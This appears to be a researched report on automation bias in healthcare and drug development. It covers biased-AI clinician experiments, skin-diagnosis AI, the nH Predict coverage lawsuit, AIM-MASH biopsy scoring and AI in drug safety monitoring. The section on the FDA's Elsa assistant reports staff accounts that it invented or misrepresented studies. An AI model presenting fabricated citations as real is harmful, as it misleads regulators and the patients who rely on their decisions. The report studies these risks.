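Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested what happens when the advice is biased. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned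 that he was Muslim.

Some participants had no AI. Others got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of those who got advice saw a recommendation to call the police or medical help, while the rest saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence. The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to the other, where 1 means equal treatment.

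| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Public: African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Public: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences. With an odds ratio of 1.54, for example, clinicians who called the police for 40% of white men would call them for about 51% of African-American men.

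The clinicians seem to have trusted the biased model about as much as an unbiased one. A recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82 when it came from the biased model and by 2.74 when it came from the unbiased one, so the inequality came from the advice.

This kind of bias is hard to notice in a single case. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes it from the occasional mistakes that experiments usually introduce. A clinician may recognise an occasional mistake because it doesn't fit the patient, but sending the police to one agitated man can look defensible. The pattern appears only when someone compares many such decisions.

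The flags had much less influence than the recommendations, and a rough comparison of the published intervals suggests that the difference was not due to chance. The evidence that flags made treatment more equal is weaker. The fall from 1.49 to 0.79 for Muslim men is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the fall from 1.54 to 1.12 for African-American men could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). Flags also reduced the unbiased model's influence on clinicians, from an odds ratio of 2.74 to 1.57, so softer wording makes clinicians less likely to follow good advice.

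Clinicians still followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that this was because the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. If so, they noticed how often it recommended the police but not that it was prejudiced, and they might have followed an equally biased model that made this recommendation at a normal rate.

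Participants may also have guarded against showing prejudice because the summaries stated the man's race outright. Indicating his race through a name or a voice instead might have revealed prejudices that the group without AI did not show.

### The same advice for two patients

A small trial with GPT-4 had a more reassuring result. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actor was a white man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the other half, and both actors read the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, then revised their answers with GPT-4's help.

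Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Goh's group concludes that AI can improve decisions without amplifying disparities. But GPT-4's suggestions did not differ by race or sex, so the trial shows only that physicians used similar advice to a similar extent for both patients. It did not test how they would respond to biased advice.

The gap between the patients also barely changed, from 16 points to 15. It favoured the Black woman, contrary to an earlier study with the same videos, perhaps because the physicians knew that a researcher was watching them. Equally good advice for both patients would also have left a gap in place if it had favoured the white man, as many people would expect. The trial had only one case and 25 physicians per video, so it could not rule out a moderate difference in how much the AI helped. The two patients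 differed in both race and sex, so opposite effects of each could have cancelled out.

Models may learn from records of unequal care. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that describes AI's role in reducing physicians' bias as uncertain, cites a study of 808 women who were eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. The odds that a Black woman reported taking one were about half those of other women. A model that learned from past prescriptions could reproduce this pattern, and a doctor with the same prescribing habits would not notice anything wrong with its advice.

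### An equally accurate model that widened a gap

A model can be equally accurate for all patients and still benefit some more than others. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each physician offered up to three diagnoses, saw an AI's suggestion and could then revise the list. Without the AI, the dermatologists named the right disease in 38% of cases and the primary-care physicians in 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

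The AI's leading diagnosis was correct 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, AI assistance raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points among primary-care physicians, while it did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

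Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for instance, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A generalist who has learned only how the rash looks on light skin might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease, or accept a wrong one because they see no reason to dismiss it.

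Physicians probably widened the gap more by rejecting or failing to use good advice than by following wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by only 1.2 points in each group of physicians, too little to explain most of a five-point widening. Physicians abandoned a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, partly because they had few correct diagnoses to abandon. If the primary-care physicians were initially right in 13% of those cases, as they were overall, they could have given up up to 15% of their correct answers. Physicians also learned the right diagnosis after every image, which may have kept them more alert than they would be in a clinic.

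Patients with dark skin probably still gained from the AI, since it raised accuracy by about eight points overall. Withholding it would have kept the accuracy gap between light and dark skin narrower, but most patients would have been worse off. A better response would be to find out why the AI helps generalists less on dark skin. Unfamiliarity is probably part of the reason, since generalists who saw mostly or only white patients had a seven-point gap even without AI.

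### Does acceptance vary more between patients or between clinicians?

These experiments provide little evidence on whether clinicians accept *wrong* advice more readily for some patients than for others. One reason to expect this is that Rosbach's pathologists followed the AI more closely when its figure resembled their own mistaken estimate. Clinicians and models that have both seen few patients of a certain kind may make the same mistakes about them, and the AI would then seem to confirm the clinician's error. If this conjecture is right, acceptance of wrong advice would be highest in the group with the most errors, as in the example with 60 wrong decisions.

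Differences between clinicians are easier to see than differences between patients. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, a 2025 study, nine evaluators made treatment decisions for the same eight lung cancer patients with and without AI. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 44% to 78% between patients, but from 0% to 100% between evaluators. With only nine decisions per patient, chance could easily explain the range between patients, but it could hardly explain why two evaluators never changed a decision. For liver cancer, chance could explain both ranges. The study counted changes rather than errors, but it suggests that a patient's exposure to an AI's mistakes may depend heavily on who treats them.

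Patients who mostly see junior staff or generalists may be harmed more by automation bias, though they also have more to gain when the AI is right. In Dratsch's mammography study, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy more among inexperienced radiologists than among experienced ones. In Groh's experiment, primary-care physicians revised their diagnoses more often than dermatologists did.

### Patients whom models have rarely seen

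Models tend to be least reliable for the kinds of patients who are scarce in their training data, and those patients are usually scarce in the tests too. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients, including 20 children, and the model is wrong about two of the children. Its true error rate for children could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 4% and 12%, the hospital would need about 180 patients from each group. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, finding 180 cases would mean searching the records of 1.8 million people.

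Studies of medical AI often don't report which patients were in their data. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses for the diagnosis and monitoring* covered 64 studies of AI for skin conditions other than benign or malignant lesions. Only 12 reported the participants' ethnicity or skin type, and only 24 tested the AI on independent data, in a clinic or on new patients. Doctors would therefore usually have no evidence to help them judge how far to trust such a tool on dark skin.

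The argument that the groups below are at greater risk rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Children's normal values differ from adults' and change with age. A heart rate of 130 is normal for a baby but alarming in a resting adult, so a model trained on adults could raise false alarms. A paediatrician would dismiss them, but a doctor who rarely treats babies might not.

A model may falsely reassure clinicians about pregnant patients. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, usually falls during pregnancy, so a level that is normal for other adults can be a sign of kidney trouble. A model that does not account for pregnancy would not flag that level, and a clinician who waited for a warning would make an omission error.

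Older people with several illnesses are at greater risk even if the AI is as accurate for them as for anyone else, because they receive more of its outputs. If each output has a 4% chance of being wrong and clinicians accept 30% of wrong ones, a patient with one output has a 1.2% chance of a wrong decision. A patient with ten has an 11% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. Software that assesses one disease at a time may also recommend a treatment that worsens another, such as an anti-inflammatory drug that helps a patient's arthritis but worsens their heart failure. Clinical trials often exclude such patients, so clinicians may have little other evidence to check the advice against.

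A rare disease is an unlikely explanation for any one patient's symptoms, so a model that ranks diagnoses by probability will usually be right to put it low on the list, but it will be wrong for the few patients who have the disease. Their doctors may never have seen a case and so may not think of the disease themselves. An LLM trained on text about the disease could help these patients more than most, but a list that omits it could lead their doctors to stop considering other diagnoses.

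### Clinics with no specialist

A second opinion can catch an AI's mistake. Primary-care physicians in Groh's experiment said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often than patients with light skin, which is sensible because they diagnosed conditions on dark skin less accurately. Patients don't have this safeguard if their clinic has no dermatologist within reach.

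A lone generalist may also have good reason not to check. In the earlier example, a check took 3 units of effort and prevented an average loss of 4 units. If a generalist who lacks specialist knowledge catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the same check prevents an average loss of 2 units and is no longer worth the effort. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found a signal of over-reliance in a similar setting, where physicians could examine the simulated patient and use simple tests but could not order advanced investigations.

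Such clinics also have the most to gain. Primary-care physicians using Groh's ordinary AI were still five percentage points less accurate than dermatologists working alone, but they were four points more accurate than the dermatologists when they used an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time.

Developers have often built their models for other patients. *Deep learning for AI-based diagnosis of skin-related neglected tropical diseases* notes that much of the research on skin AI concerns pigmented lesions such as melanoma, or inflammatory conditions in people with lighter skin. More than a billion people, mainly in poor communities, have or are at risk of neglected tropical diseases that affect the skin. A model that wasn't trained on these diseases will suggest the most similar condition it was trained on, and a clinic with no specialist will struggle to recognize the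 error.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Harm also depends on whether patients can get a wrong decision reversed. This is an issue in a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has used the tool for the group's Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of the public insurance for older Americans.

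The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement. According to the complaint, which cites reporting by the news site STAT, the company set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target would make more sense as an average over many patients. Staff could then keep one patient longer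 than predicted only if others left sooner.

UnitedHealth denies both the target and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly working on continuing stays, may approve care but not refuse it. Only its physicians, who number about 122, may refuse care, and the company says they decide case by case without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing a patient's need for care.

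The complaint also says that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". This widely repeated figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not on a test of the predictions. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients across Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12% of refused requests in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. About ten of every 100 refusals were therefore overturned and two upheld, and nobody knows how many of the other 88 were wrong. The complaint claims that only 0.2% of patients appeal, but it cites data on a different kind of insurance.

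Low appeal rates affect which patients are harmed most. If two groups each receive 100 wrong refusals and win 90% of their appeals, a group that appeals half of them is left with 55, and a group that appeals 5% is left with about 95. People who are frail, confused or without family to help are likely to be in the second group.

Even if the plaintiffs are right about the targets, that would not establish automation bias. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week but ends the stay for fear of dismissal is complying under pressure, like the nurse Melissa Beebe with her sepsis alert. Automation bias would mean that the coordinator over-relied on the tool, assuming the patient was ready because the software predicted it. Even on the insurer's account, the prediction may have a subtler influence. It helps set review dates, so it may affect when a physician first considers refusing care,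 even if that physician never sees it, though no filing shows that this caused wrong refusals.

The courts have not decided how nH Predict was used. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two contract claims proceed and held that federal law preempted most of the others. The remaining question is whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, not whether its use of AI broke insurance law.

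In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) expressly deferred the question of whether the tool determined coverage. It cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and review procedures, and any of the three could have raised the rate. The court also ordered the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for its coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether staff had reason to fear departing from the tool's predictions, but not what staff believed about the predictions.

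*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek the court's permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

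## How can over-reliance distort drug discovery, clinical trials and regulatory review?

A drug must pass many tests before approval, and these usually reveal when an AI model has overrated a compound. Laboratory tests may show within weeks that a highly ranked molecule is inactive, and animal studies and clinical trials can show later that it doesn't work. But no later test reveals that a model wrongly rejected a good compound or excluded a suitable patient from a trial.

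| Step | Who reviews the AI's output | What they can check | An error that shows | An error that tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing compounds | Chemists and biologists | The structure, then a laboratory test | An inactive compound, within weeks | An active compound that nobody tests |
| Predicting harmful impurities | Toxicologists | The structure, similar chemicals, sometimes a laboratory test | A false alarm, if someone tests the impurity | A harmful impurity that the software clears |
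| Finding trial patients | Trial staff | The patient's record | An unsuitable patient, usually before treatment | A suitable patient missing from the list |
| Reading biopsies | A pathologist | The same slide | A gross misreading, at once | A score that is slightly wrong |
| Reviewing the application | The regulator's scientists | The company's data and published research | An invented objection, when the company replies | An invented reassurance, or a missing study |

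Few experiments appear to have given chemists, trial staff or regulatory reviewers deliberately wrong AI advice, so many of the claims below are extrapolated from studies of clinicians.

### Compounds that nobody tests

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 compounds are active against a disease target. A model picks 200 for laboratory testing, and 40 of them are active. That is a hit rate of 20%, compared with 1% for compounds picked at random, but the 9,800 untested compounds still include 60 active ones.

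This is selective testing, in which the model's output determines which of its predictions anyone checks. The model found only 40% of the active compounds, but the chemists can't calculate that figure because they don't know there were 100. The hit rate can even improve as more active compounds are missed. If the chemists tested only the model's top 50 and found 20 active compounds, the hit rate would double to 40%, but they would leave 80 active compounds untested instead of 60.

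The loss may not matter, because a drug project needs a few good starting points, and 200 compounds picked at random would have yielded only about two. It matters more if the missed compounds differ from the ones the model found. A model trained on existing drugs may rank similar molecules higher and miss a new chemical family with fewer side effects. If the company then retrains the model on the 200 results, it learns mostly about the kinds of molecules it already ranked highly.

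Selective testing happens even when chemists trust the model exactly as much as they should. Over-reliance adds to the loss when a chemist has good reason to test a compound but drops it because the model ranked it low. In a clinical experiment, this could count as a negative consultation, but here the compound is never tested, so nobody finds out whether the chemist was right.

Testing a random sample of the rejected compounds would help, but few of those compounds are active. A sample of 200 would contain 1.2 active compounds on average and would have a 29% chance of containing none. The company would need to test about 480 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It might do better to test low-ranked compounds that its chemists favour for reasons they can state.

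Researchers could measure over-reliance more cheaply by using an old collection of compounds that have all been tested already. They could ask chemists to choose 200 compounds, first unaided and then with a model's ranking that contains known errors, and count the active compounds that the chemists drop from their first selection.

### Impurities that software clears

Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, some of which can damage DNA and cause cancer. The M7 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets technical standards for drug regulators and companies, covers these mutagenic impurities. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* explains that the usual limit for long-term use is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical risk of one extra cancer per 100,000 people.

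The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Companies often can't isolate or make enough of an impurity to test it, so the guideline, issued in 2014, lets them predict the result from the chemical's structure. It was the first international guideline to formally endorse such predictions as an alternative to biological tests in assessing risks to human health, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*.

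A company must use two kinds of software. One applies expert rules linking chemical structures to mutations, and the other uses a statistical model built from past Ames results. According to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, if neither finds a warning sign, the company can conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern, and the guideline recommends no further testing. If the two disagree, or one can't handle the structure, an expert can review the evidence and reach a conclusion. Experts may also question predictions on which both programs agree, but the guideline gives no procedure for doing so.

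Adding a second program helps only if it catches mutagenic impurities that the first one misses. Suppose 100 impurities are mutagenic and each program misses 20 of them. If the misses are independent, both programs will miss about four. If the second program misses half of the mutagens that the first one misses, both will miss ten. The overlap is likely to be greater than four, because the experts who write the rules and the developers who build the statistical models rely partly on the same published tests.

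*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* reports that expert review can raise the accuracy of predictions to a level that compares well with the reproducibility of the Ames test. There is little room to improve on that, because predictions can hardly match the test's results more reliably than repeat tests do. But overall accuracy doesn't show how often experts were right to overrule the software, or how often they accepted a wrong prediction they could have caught.

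Experts have also lacked an agreed way to make these judgements, which is why two Japanese scientific societies organised a workshop in Tokyo in 2016, according to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*. Specialists have since proposed several frameworks. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* adds an analysis of companies' unpublished data that estimates how likely a mutagenic impurity is to pass as harmless under different combinations of software results. Reviewers can use such estimates to decide which results deserve the most suspicion.

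Clinical research suggests that toxicologists will find errors hardest to catch when both programs wrongly clear an impurity. Such errors are rare, and two reassuring answers give a reviewer little reason to look further. A company's expert may also have more incentive to question a warning than an all-clear, because overruling a warning can save the company a test or a tighter manufacturing limit, while overruling an all-clear creates work. This is conjecture, and a conscientious toxicologist may well resist such incentives.

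The error would probably never show up in patients' health. If 100,000 people took ten times the limit throughout their lives, the theoretical risk implies about ten extra cancers. Around 40,000 of them would develop cancer anyway, and chance alone could move that number by a few hundred.

### Patients who never appear on the list

Trial staff can use AI to search medical records for patients who meet a trial's entry criteria. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 5,000 patients with a disease qualify. The software lists 120 patients, of whom 80 qualify. Staff check all 120 records and remove the 40 patients who don't qualify, so everyone they invite is eligible. But however carefully they check the list, they won't find the 20 eligible patients the software missed.

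The software may still be an improvement, since staff who search thousands of records by hand also miss people. If they used to find 60 of the 100, the trial now recruits faster. But staff and doctors who over-rely on the software may stop looking for patients elsewhere. A doctor who would once have suggested a patient may make an omission error by assuming that the software has already screened and rejected that patient.

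The patients the software misses may also differ from those it finds. Suppose 20 of the 100 eligible patients have records that the software reads poorly, perhaps because their history is in scanned letters from another hospital. If it finds 8 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80, patients with such records make up 20% of all eligible patients but only 10% of the eligible patients on the list. If they tend to be older or sicker, the trial will give doctors less evidence about how the drug works in such people.

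Wrongly including a patient is easier to detect. If the software overlooks poor kidney function, a blood test before the first dose will usually reveal it. If the reason for exclusion is a past event, such as a seizure mentioned in one old letter, the patient depends more on staff reading the records.

### Liver biopsies scored with AIM-MASH

The best-documented case of AI review in drug trials concerns metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). A biopsy often determines both whether a patient can join a trial and whether the drug has worked. Pathologists score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooned (swollen) cells from 0 to 2, and fibrosis from 0 to 4, but even experts often disagree on the scores.

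AIM-MASH, made by the American company PathAI, proposes all four scores. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed it for trials in February 2025, the first time the agency had qualified an AI-based method of this kind. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which uses the tool's older name, AIM-NASH, defines its role in drug development as an aid to a single pathologist, who accepts or rejects each score.

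The pathologist first decides whether the sample is good enough, then reviews the AI's scores alongside the slide. If the pathologist's score is within one point of the AI's, the AI's score stands. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

A difference of one fibrosis stage can matter a lot, because trials commonly count a one-stage improvement as a success. A pathologist who would have chosen stage 2 must still sign off on the AI's stage 3. The pathologist is complying with a rule, as Melissa Beebe did when she followed the sepsis protocol, and this happens even without automation bias.

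In the main validation study, the researchers used 1,501 biopsies from three trials. Panels of experts set the reference scores. Eight other pathologists read the slides unaided, and six used the AI. The table shows their agreement with the reference as a weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A two-point difference counts as twice as much disagreement as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

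| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The AI clearly helped with inflammation and ballooned cells, the two features on which pathologists agree least, but made no real difference to fat or fibrosis. Adding a pathologist to the AI changed almost nothing. The largest gain, 0.017 for fibrosis, could easily be due to chance, and the figure for pathologists with AI covers 23 fewer slides.

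The EMA noticed this pattern while assessing the tool and asked the company for data showing that human supervision was useful. In PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, the company agreed that the algorithm did at least as well as a pathologist alone. It argued for keeping a pathologist on practical grounds, because a new kind of drug or staining method might cause the algorithm to make errors, and because someone must judge the sample's quality and look for other diseases. These are good reasons, but they are not data showing that pathologists catch wrong scores.

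The two-point rule gives pathologists few chances to change the AI's scores, because they differed from it by two stages in only 0.27% of cases for fat and 1.83% for fibrosis. PathAI argues that tight control over changes keeps scoring consistent. That argument is persuasive for inflammation and ballooned cells, where letting pathologists change scores freely would probably bring back the errors that the AI removes. It is less persuasive for fibrosis, which pathologists scored about as well as the AI did.

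The validation study didn't deliberately include wrong AI scores or record each pathologist's own score just before they saw the AI's, so it can't show how much the pathologists deferred to the AI. The rate of disagreement hints that they did defer. They differed from the AI by one stage in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. But unaided pathologists matched the reference fibrosis stage in only 54.1% of cases, and the AI matched it in 63.5%. A pathologist and the AI working independently would probably disagree in more than 22% of cases. Some pathologists may have moved towards the AI's score, while others may not have bothered to record a difference that would change nothing.

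The rule also makes pathologists appear to agree more than they would if they judged independently. On the slides that several pathologists read with AI, their inflammation scores agreed perfectly (kappa of 1), while kappas for pairs of pathologists working without AI ranged from −0.047 to 0.466. Consistent scoring is useful in a trial, but two pathologists who approve the same AI score have not confirmed it independently.

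#### What a wrong score does to a trial

Errors equally common in the treatment and placebo groups usually make a drug look less effective. Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients and a placebo helps 20%. If the readings detect 80% of real improvements and report a false improvement in 10% of other patients, the measured rates will be 38% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the trial would need about twice as many patients to detect it. An AI that reads more accurately than a pathologist could therefore help an effective drug succeed, even if nobody corrects the AI's remaining errors.

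The danger is greater if the drug changes the tissue in a way that makes the AI misread it, because the errors would occur mainly in the treatment group and could make an ineffective drug look effective. A pathologist might notice, but a consistent one-stage error would pass under the two-point rule. PathAI plans to compare trial cases with expert consensus scores and track one-point differences, which could reveal the problem if the comparison includes enough treated patients.

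EMA also looked at past trials that PathAI had rescored with the algorithm alone. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, the AI's scores showed that 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo improved by at least two points on a combined score, compared with 56% and 26% in the central reader's scores. The difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant in both cases. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the AI's scores gave a significant result. The agency saw changes in both directions across the trials and concluded that there was no suspicion of systematic bias. That is reassuring about the drugs in those trials, but less so about drugs that work in new ways.

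Whether an AI or a pathologist reads the slides can also change who enters a trial. The AI was 9.3 percentage points better than unaided pathologists at recognising patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, the group that many trials recruit, but 8.6 points worse at excluding other patients. If 600 of 1,000 screened patients truly had stage 2 or 3, trials using the AI would correctly accept about 56 more of them than trials using unaided pathologists, but would also wrongly accept about 34 more of the other 400. Patients whom the AI scores as unsuitable still have a pathologist look at their slides, unlike patients missing from a recruitment list.

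In December, the FDA (2025) qualified the tool, the first AI drug development tool it has qualified. It based the decision on evidence that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The FDA said that pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation, but that responsibility means less where the score doesn't change when a pathologist disagrees by one point.

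### Elsa and the FDA's reviewers

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an LLM assistant that helps its staff read, write and summarise documents. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

More serious complaints followed in July. Six current and former FDA officials told CNN that Elsa could summarise meetings but had cited studies that don't exist, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real research. One said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

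The FDA's replies were inconsistent. A headline from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the agency said Elsa can't hallucinate. But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models. Engadget described the agency's leadership as apparently unfazed.

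These anonymous accounts are good evidence that Elsa made up some studies. But staff could describe only the errors that somebody had caught, so the accounts can't show how often this happened or whether the fake studies affected any decision about a drug.

The FDA (2026) launched version 4.0 of Elsa in May, with document drafting, data analysis, web search and custom agents. It also began connecting Elsa to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data, so that staff no longer have to upload documents to each chat. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference, says that the FDA is bringing these tools into application review and inspection planning. Staff also use Elsa and related tools to review literature, draft documents and handle public records requests.

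According to the FDA, human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analyses and how staff use its outputs. Officials at the conference said that reviewers used to spend about half their time gathering information, and that AI is dramatically reducing that time. Checking everything thoroughly would use up some of the time saved.

Some errors take longer to find than others. Suppose Elsa summarises 30 studies. Confirming that each study exists might take a minute, or half an hour in all. Confirming that the summary describes each one correctly might take 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in all. To find out whether Elsa left out an important study, the reviewer would have to search again, which is much of the work the summary was supposed to save. A rushed reviewer would therefore be most likely to catch invented studies and least likely to catch omissions. A newer model that rarely invents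 studies would leave mainly the errors that take longer to find.

Companies provide a further check, but only against errors that hurt them. If a reviewer raises an objection based on an invented study, the company has a strong incentive to look it up and complain. Skadden already advises companies to scrutinise the agency's letters for AI-generated reasoning. Companies don't have the same incentive to challenge an invented study that makes their drug look safer. Another reviewer or an outside adviser might notice the mistake. Otherwise it may be discovered only through reports of harm after approval, if at all.

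Staff shortages at the FDA could make thorough checking harder. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the previous year. If the agency uses the time that Elsa saves to cover vacant posts, reviewers will have less of it for checking Elsa's output. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, had also reported in July that turnover among senior leaders had made the future pace of the agency's AI programme uncertain.

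## What happens in drug safety monitoring and manufacturing?

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm, so once a drug is approved, companies and regulators rely on reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and pharmacists. These reports may be the last chance to notice a danger a regulator's reviewer overlooked. AI now helps process the reports, and a mistake at this stage can hide the harm they describe. CIOMS acknowledges that drug safety monitoring has little experience of testing people and AI together, so any estimate of how often safety staff accept wrong AI output has to come from studies of clinicians.

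### From a single report to a safety signal

A valid report needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product, as Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*. Staff enter the details in a database and code the reporter's words in standard terms, so that "threw up all night" becomes "vomiting". They check for duplicates, because a patient, a doctor and a hospital may all report the same event.

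Staff also decide whether the reaction was serious. *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance* (2026) defines a serious event as one that results in death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, disability, a birth defect or another serious medical event. An expert then considers whether the drug is likely to have caused the reaction, and the company sends the report to regulators.

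Analysts search the accumulated reports for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

reporting ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

If 30 of 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 5,000 of 1,000,000 reports on other drugs, the ratio is 3% ÷ 0.5%, or 6. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the drug harms the liver. Earlier mistakes in processing the reports distort the ratio. If software coded ten of the 30 liver failures under a vaguer term, the ratio falls to 4 and the signal looks weaker than it is. If ten of the 30 were unrecognised duplicates, the ratio should have been about 4 instead of 6.

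CIOMS lists the AI systems in routine use that their owners have described publicly:

| Step | What staff decide | Examples of routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reports | Whether a published article describes a side effect | The EU's database, EudraVigilance, and the Dutch centre Lareb |
| Coding | Which standard term fits | Drug names in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database |
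| Duplicate check | Whether two reports describe the same event | VigiBase and the FDA's database |
| Triage | Which reports need attention first | The Swedish regulator and some companies |
| Search for patterns | Which drugs and reactions to investigate | VigiBase, Lareb, other regulators and companies |

Some of this dates from the late 1990s, when simple statistical rules began flagging unusual pairs of drugs and reactions for analysts. LLMs are newer, and CIOMS describes early trials in which they summarise cases, search safety documents and draft letters asking reporters for more information. Companies may use much more AI than the table shows, because they often buy it from vendors who publish nothing about it. Even so, *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK) states that safety teams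 still screen the scientific literature mostly by hand.

### A serious reaction marked as non-serious

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a woman on a new heart drug "fainted and spent the night on a ward". The hospital stay makes the reaction serious, but the company's software doesn't recognise "spent the night on a ward" as a hospital stay. It codes the reaction as a faint and marks the report non-serious. The company has 15 days to send a serious report to the regulator and 90 days to send a non-serious one.

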